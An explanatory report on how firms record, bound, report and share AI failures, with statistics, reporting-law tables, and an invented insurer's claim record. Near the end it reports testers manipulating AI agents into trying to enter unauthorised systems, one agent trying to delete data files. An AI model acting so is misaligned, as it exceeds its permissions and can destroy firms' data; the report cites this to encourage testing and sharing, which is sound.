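If assessors check 3,000 outputs and find no harmful errors, the 95% upper bound on the harmful error rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. When assessors find no harmful errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate bound. If they had found one in the 3,000 outputs, the bound would have been about 1 in 630.

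Now suppose nobody checked the outputs, and the firm relies on an incident file that contains no harmful errors. If only a tenth of such errors would ever reach the file, 3,000 outputs provide no more evidence than 300 checked ones:

3 ÷ (3,000 × 10%) = 1 in 100

For a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, the first bound still allows ten harmful errors a day and the second allows 100.

Both calculations assume that the sample resembles future work and that errors occur independently. A sample from a quiet June may contain no storm claims. Errors from a faulty prompt occur in clusters, so 3,000 outputs that share one prompt may give the firm less evidence than 3,000 independent outputs would.

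Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the harm each failure could cause. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as credit decisions and medical triage. Each critical failure counts as three, so the limit allows one critical failure per 3,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that critical failures are within this limit, a firm would need to check 9,000 outputs and find none. The limit is Bajaj's own suggestion, but any firm that calls its system safe needs to set one.

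A hospital might want fewer than one in a million outputs to contain a fatal error. Showing this from outcomes would take 3 million fully checked outputs with no fatal errors. At three minutes each, the checking would take 150,000 hours, and the vendor would almost certainly change the model before anyone finished. A hospital therefore can't establish such a low rate from outcomes alone. It also has to test its barriers and estimate how likely they are to fail together, as nuclear regulators do.

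### Failures that seldom become incidents

Some failures go unrecorded even when people are willing to report them. Bajaj calls it "evaluation blindness" when a measurement gives the same reading whether or not the system is failing, and no other signal reveals the difference. One example is a broken check that never triggers.

Bajaj classified 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and other sources. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation itself, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without those five, the share falls to 14 of 31 (45%). The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure faults and 720 hours (30 days) for evaluation failures.

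The sample is small and skewed towards severe cases, so the 53% isn't an estimate for AI failures in general. The sample also includes only failures that somebody found. Bajaj believes evaluation failures are substantially undercounted, because users rarely have a complaint that anyone could trace to a faulty test.

One of Bajaj's cases shows how records can blame people for a system's errors. The UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software rather than AI in the modern sense, produced false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Auditors accepted the system's figures as true. For years, anyone counting incidents in those files would have found hundreds of apparent thefts that were really software errors.

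Some errors are visible only across many cases. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. No single case can show that the device is wrong, because a patient with an 80% risk may still be healthy. A report about one patient has no place to compare the prediction with the result for the whole group. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting a malfunction.

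Slow harm is also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that gradual effects such as growing dependence on an AI system rarely produce an event to report. An insurer could have a similar problem if its AI-written letters made customers slightly less likely to appeal. Each letter might pass review, and the fall in appeals would look like an improvement. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, there is no repayment outcome to record.

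### Old records and new failures

Even a complete record covers only the version of the system in use at the time. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. A report on an earlier version may describe a fault that an update has since fixed, and it can't show faults that later updates introduced.

Problems also take time to surface. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days. A hospital could therefore have used many of these devices for a year without incident before they were recalled.

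A firm can use its records to estimate the chance that its next failure will be of a new kind. If 16 of its 160 confirmed failures are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised this estimate, which works because kinds seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. It assumes that the next failure comes from the same system doing the same work, and that people would notice it as readily as the earlier ones. If an insurer replaces a model that scores claims with an agent that can pay them, it cannot use the old records to estimate how often the agent will pay the wrong person.

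### What a biased record can still prove

Records with these faults can still reveal a hazard, because one verified case is enough to show that the hazard exists. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that under-reporting makes MAUDE unsuitable for measuring how common an event is, but its reports still indicate the types of risk patients face. The FAA gives similar advice about the pilot reports that NASA collects.

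Babic and colleagues describe two reports about a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. In both, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, though neither patient suffered severe harm. Two reports are too few to show how often this happens, but any hospital with a similar system can send a test alert the day it reads them and check who receives it.

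The number of separate, verified cases in the records also sets a lower bound on the true number of failures. Mengesha and colleagues consider the public databases reasonable for this purpose, even with some incidents counted twice, because under-reporting is so widespread. A firm should be stricter with its own files. The chatbot study used 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 to estimate between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two entries about general patterns. A total like that depends on how someone interpreted an article, so it isn't a count of verified cases.

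A sound lower bound on the number of errors can disprove a claim of safety but can't establish one. Suppose a vendor promises no more than one serious error in 200,000 outputs, and a bank verifies 12 separate serious errors in 600,000. At the promised rate, the bank would expect no more than three, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 14,000. Any errors missing from the bank's records would strengthen the case against the vendor.

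## Reporting and sharing records outside the firm

The bank verified those 12 serious errors, and its evidence could help the vendor's other customers. A regulator may require the bank to report some of the errors, but probably nobody requires it to tell another bank. Most reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred, so sharing a near miss outside the firm is usually voluntary.

### What firms must report

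| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | No |
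| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A financial firm, to its supervisor | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours; a final report a month later | No, though firms may volunteer serious cyber threats |
| US bank notification rule | A bank, to its federal regulator | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | No |
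| US device reporting | A manufacturer, to the FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | Yes, as malfunctions |
| US device reporting | A hospital, to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA for deaths | Death or serious injury | 10 working days | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A manufacturer, to a national authority | A fault that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |

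The European Commission proposed changes to the device rules in December 2025, so a manufacturer should confirm those deadlines before relying on them.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems. The rules for those systems don't start to apply until December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights law. A bank that uses another company's credit model must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities.

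DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that could cause data loss or crosses at least two other thresholds. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than two hours' downtime and costs above €100,000. An AI system that wrongly refuses 3,000 loans while working normally might not count as an incident, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems.

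Neither European law clearly requires a report on the burst-pipe claim. The AI note-taker that wrote ten times the right morphine dose may not count as a medical device in the United States, and no patient was harmed. The most instructive records at both firms would therefore stay internal unless someone decided to share them.

Reporting rules that cover only serious harm leave out nearly all safety events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety events caused major harm and 82% caused none. Vague wording lets firms leave out more. When American car manufacturers had unclear instructions about which defect documents to hand over, some denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

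Precise wording can also leave a loophole. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Why firms keep the rest to themselves

Records of AI errors can be used against a firm in lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute, as the orders against UnitedHealth showed. Legal advice is privileged, and documents prepared for litigation usually have some protection, but a routine incident log has neither. Sending a privileged analysis to a trade body may end the privilege. If a firm adds a check after an error, federal evidence rules stop a plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence,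 but they don't keep the error itself out of court.

Privacy law restricts what a firm can share. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital can share records freely once it has de-identified them. It can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and any date more precise than a year, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing dates may hide how an error unfolded, but the hospital can keep intervals, such as "antibiotics four hours late". American banks face separate limits on sharing customers' financial information. EU privacy law still applies after a firm removes names if someone could work out who the people are.

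Sharing is more restricted for money laundering records, because American law forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists. Banks use those reports to judge whether their alerts were justified, so one bank can't see which of another's alerts proved right. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they exchange information about suspected laundering, but it doesn't let them share the reports themselves. A bank can still warn others that its AI misses payments split across many accounts, provided the warning doesn't reveal that a report exists.

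Supervisory findings are also confidential: an examiner's criticism of a bank's model belongs to the regulator, and the bank generally needs permission to disclose it. Confidentiality encourages banks and examiners to be frank with each other, but it also means ten banks can receive the same criticism without learning that they share a problem. Only the regulator can see the pattern, and it could publish a warning without naming any bank.

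Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other. Two lenders that compare wrongful refusals might also reveal lending terms that could help them coordinate. Sharing details of a faulty data field is much safer than sharing prices. American agencies once offered a safe harbour for exchanging price and cost data in healthcare if an outside party collected the data, it was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none with more than a quarter of the total. The agencies withdrew the safe harbour in 2023 as outdated. Its conditions are still sensible precautions, but meeting them no longer guarantees protection.

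A record without names can still identify someone if the case is rare. Suppose a region has 2 million people and a disease affects one in 100,000, so 20 people there have it. If half are men and one in ten of those men is in his seventies, "a man in his seventies with this disease" describes one person. Colleagues may also recognise the nurse who reported the error. Removing the disease's name from the record would protect the patient, but it might also remove information needed to explain why the AI failed.

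Shared records may be hard to combine because firms classify the same failure differently. One insurer might file the burst-pipe refusal under "missing document" and another under "wrong decision", and someone combining their figures would find two small problems instead of one large one. *Response to Consultation*, comments from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to the Financial Stability Board, proposes a common minimum set of categories. A reviewer can use AIUC's lists of sources, failures and consequences internally. For sharing, AIUC adds how and how quickly someone detected the problem, the system's configuration and outside providers, the control that limited the loss, and whether the correction worked. The control may be the most useful item for another firm, because that firm can test the same control on its own cases.

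### A private advantage or a public good

The commercial value of the records is harder to deal with, because removing names doesn't reduce it. Catalini and colleagues tell companies to rent general AI models but keep their own context and verification data strictly private. Yet they tell governments that such data should be a public good, because otherwise "errors discovered by one firm" will "be repeated by others".

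Sharing a warning can benefit an industry but lose money for the firm that prepares it. Suppose one of ten insurers spends $5,000 preparing a warning that saves each of the other nine $20,000. The industry gains $175,000, but the insurer that wrote the warning loses $5,000 and helps nine competitors, so each insurer would prefer that another did the work.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund certified datasets and outcome registries for each sector, and to pay independent researchers to test widely used systems. They would require firms in critical sectors to use compatible incident categories and audit formats. They also recommend using blockchains to share safety information without exposing sensitive data. This last recommendation is less convincing. People can use a blockchain to check that nobody has altered a record, but they could still identify a patient from his record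 if he is the only man in his seventies with a rare disease, and a privacy mistake is difficult to undo on a permanent ledger.

The main objection to compulsory sharing is that it could leave fewer good records to share. An insurer that must give its best analyses to competitors may investigate less or write less down. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that economists have studied this kind of trade-off carefully for patents but have no equally robust account of trade secrets. It also notes that regulators routinely see confidential information in other fields, for example when they inspect drug factories. That access rests on a settled view of what the firm must do, and governments often don't yet know what to require for AI.

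A reasonable compromise is for firms to share warnings about hazards but keep their case records private. The invented insurer can warn others that its system refuses claims when the plumber's report is missing, without sharing 500 failure records and its experts' answers. Competitors would still have to test a check on their own claims, so the insurer would keep most of its advantage. The public would gain less than from a full registry, because a warning doesn't include the cases needed to measure how often a check misses errors or raises false alarms. Governments could partly fill that gap by paying for a smaller set of complete cases, either synthetic or shared with consent.

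### Legal protection for hospitals

American hospitals have the strongest legal protection against having their reports used in lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can prepare an analysis for a patient safety organization (PSO) and report it in confidence. With narrow exceptions, a plaintiff can't obtain the analysis or use it in court.

The protection doesn't cover the patient's chart or records the hospital keeps for another purpose. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. An AI system's ordinary logs would probably remain available to a plaintiff, even if the hospital sent copies to a PSO. A hospital should therefore decide before an investigation which documents belong in the protected process. The privilege covers healthcare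 providers, so a bank or an insurer can't use it for its own AI failures.

Hospitals that take part seem to value the arrangement. In a 2019 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a PSO. Of those, 97% considered it valuable and 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future events. The last two figures reflect the hospitals' opinions, not a measured fall in harm.

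CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is less convinced that healthcare is a good model. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, it concludes that voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Legal protection removes one reason not to report, but it doesn't help busy nurses recognise AI errors or ensure that hospitals use the same form.

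### Banks that pool their losses

ORX, the banks' loss-data consortium, tackles free-riding by sharing data only with members that contribute. Members submit operational losses of at least €20,000 in a common format, and ORX removes the banks' identities before returning the pooled data. A bank that has had one large payment error can then see how often similar errors cost its peers much more.

Members of a loss data exchange share definitions, get something in return for their data and don't have to publish their mistakes. But loss data leaves out most near misses, as well as wrongful refusals that cost the bank nothing at first. An AI system could harm thousands of applicants without producing a loss large enough to submit. A similar exchange for AI would need to accept cases based on their potential harm.

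Regulation also gave large banks a reason to share loss data. Under older Basel rules, a bank that used its own model to set capital for operational risk had to include external loss data. The newer standard formula uses the bank's own losses and size, which weakens that incentive. But ORX has kept its members, so the data must be useful for other purposes, such as imagining severe losses a bank has never had. There seems to be no public estimate of how many losses ORX has prevented.

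### What worked for pilots and failed on the railways

Aviation's confidential reporting system depends on more than confidentiality. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA, which runs the system, can't punish pilots and, unlike a regulator, has no reputational reason to discourage bad news.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied much of this and had NASA run a similar programme for near misses on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. The same operator and much the same promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

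Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines, because the companies compete intensely over information about their models and few of their workers belong to the kind of union that helps to run some aviation programmes. Banks, insurers and hospitals are closer to airlines in some respects, because they have established regulators and trade bodies, although the railways had those too. Members of a new exchange will probably leave if they get nothing useful from it, so it could begin with one narrow problem that several firms already have, such as AI letters that cite withdrawn policy terms, and send members a tested warning within weeks.

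### Insurers that price AI risk

An insurer that covers AI failures has a direct financial reason to collect records. Suppose it covers 50 banks for a year and pays one claim of $1 million. The average cost is $20,000 per bank. But even if every claim costs exactly $1 million, the 95% confidence interval for the expected cost runs from about $500 to $111,000 per bank, which is too wide for an underwriter to set a sensible price from this claim alone.

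Near misses could help because they are more common and show which controls banks depend on. Catalini and colleagues therefore argue that governments would have to enforce standard incident reports and auditable logs before an insurance market could work. They also want companies that deploy highly autonomous systems to carry insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the possible harm. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the most widespread failures, since one faulty model could produce claims from 50 banks in the same week.

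The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and AIUC offers insurance for AI agents. But insurers publish little about claims, so outsiders can't tell whether their prices reflect real differences in safety. A bank may also withhold near misses if it expects them to raise its premium. The insurer could make this less likely by basing the premium on the quality of the bank's checks instead of the number of reports, and by promising not to raise it for a near miss the bank reports promptly.

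### Seven choices for a reporting system

These arrangements differ because they serve different purposes. Wei and Heim identify seven design choices in any reporting system, drawing on nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of this table applies those choices to an invented near-miss exchange for insurers.

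| Choice | Options | Near-miss exchange for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside observers, employees, companies, government | Insurers and their staff report to an independent body |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, including wrongful refusals |
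| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The body shares warnings with members |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of its other design choices. People who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer a mistake, so few systems try to serve both purposes. Separate systems usually work better, as in aviation. For sharing records, confidentiality works better than full anonymity because an analyst can call the reporter with questions, such as which document was missing.

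Mandatory reporting is still useful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that rules requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. An estimated 90% of reports in the FDA's main database come from device manufacturers that are required to file them. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short early report followed by a fuller one, so a regulator can act while the firm investigates.

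Firms also need reports from people outside the industry. In a European survey, consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. An insurer's complaints staff will therefore hear about failures that are never reported to a regulator. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies are all involved in reporting pesticide harms, which can appear far from the farm. Similarly, a hospital, a charity or a lawyer might bring a wrongful AI refusal to light.

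CSET argues for combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, individuals and companies could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. The government would set minimum requirements and a common classification, which each industry could adapt. A separate board, like those that investigate transport accidents, would look for the causes of significant incidents.

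The argument for combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting is sound, because each channel misses different failures. Compulsory reports leave out near misses, voluntary reports leave out firms that prefer to stay silent, and the public can't see an error that staff corrected. But CSET bases its case on a review of existing systems, not a trial of the combined one. Some events would also be reported through more than one channel, so someone would have to match the reports before counting events. CSET would let industries keep special privacy rules, but a common reporting form still wouldn't resolve the secrecy of suspicious activity reports.

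Few governments have anything close to such a system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness for the most capable AI systems, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, but they don't set up a way for banks to share records of faulty refusal letters.

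### The Financial Stability Board's advice

Financial firms now have international advice on sharing records. The Financial Stability Board published its final report on responsible AI adoption on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from selection to use. Smaller firms and less risky uses may not need to apply them as fully.

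Practice 11 of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation draft from June, described firms securely sharing information about AI incidents, near misses and unusual or worsening performance, along with lessons learned. It suggested using Information Sharing and Analysis Centres, through which firms already warn each other about cyberattacks.

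DIGIT's summary of the final practice mentions information-sharing but not near misses. A risk manager citing the Board in support of a near-miss exchange should quote the final wording, not the draft. DIGIT reports the revisions after consultation added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

The final report also gives an example of what firms can share without naming themselves. Testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Another insurer can run the same test without knowing which company found the problem.

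The advice has a practical weakness because the draft placed sharing under cyber and technology risk. An exchange built for reporting cyber attacks may handle reports of a manipulated AI agent well but have no category for an insurance claim refused because the file was incomplete. Banks and insurers could add one and have claims or lending experts review it. AIUC points out that any exchange would need safeguards for personal data, legal privilege and supervisory information. The Board's practices are not binding and don't override the laws protecting these.

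### Preparing one record for sharing

Suppose the invented insurer wants to share claim 20418, the refusal over the burst pipe, with an exchange run by a trade body. It could prepare the record like this:

1. Choose the recipient and the purpose. File any compulsory report first, because a voluntary report doesn't replace it.
2. Keep the original unchanged and work on a copy. If a lawsuit is likely, the firm may have to preserve every version.
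3. Have a lawyer remove privileged advice, supervisory findings and anything that could reveal a suspicious activity report. The lawyer should also check what the vendor's contract allows.
4. Remove names and reference numbers. Replace dates with intervals and exact amounts with ranges.
5. Remove prices, approval limits and anything else that could help competitors coordinate.
6. Translate the entries into the recipient's categories, and state who verified the finding.
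7. Ask someone outside the claims department to try to identify the customer, the adjuster and the insurer from public information. If that person succeeds, make the details less specific or wait until several similar cases can go out together.
8. Give the shortened record to an assessor who has never seen the case, and ask what check it suggests. If the answer is only "use a better model", the record has lost too much.

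The result might look like this:

| Field | Internal record | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20418 | A random reference that only the insurer can trace |
| Input | Claim form, six photographs, invoice dated 3 March; no plumber's report | Claim form, photographs and repair invoice; no expert report on the cause |
| System | Vendor build 4.2.1, prompt 17 | Vendor and version if the contract allows; otherwise "bought-in model with the insurer's own prompt" |
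| Output | Refusal under exclusion 4(c), confidence 0.81 | Refusal for gradual damage, shown to staff as high confidence |
| Human action | Adjuster accepted after two minutes | Reviewer accepted within five minutes |
| Reason | "Invoice mentions corrosion." | Repair invoice mentioned corrosion |
| Outcome | Reversed on appeal; $8,400 paid; known on 26 May | Reversed on appeal after an expert report arrived, two to three months later; claim of $5,000 to $10,000 |
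| Severity | Actual: moderate. Potential: high. | The same, with the exchange's definitions |
| Finding | Incomplete file; owner is the head of claims quality | Incomplete file; a second assessor agreed |
| Check | Request a plumber's report; an adjuster decides after 14 days | The same rule, with its test result |

Including the test result makes the record much more useful. The insurer can report that the rule flagged two in five old refusals, and that one in eight of those flagged had been reversed, without revealing how many claims it handles. Another insurer can then estimate how much work the rule would create before trying it.

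The insurer should keep a copy of exactly what it sent and name someone to answer questions. If it later finds that the rule delays too many valid refusals, it can use the random reference to send a correction to everyone who received the original.
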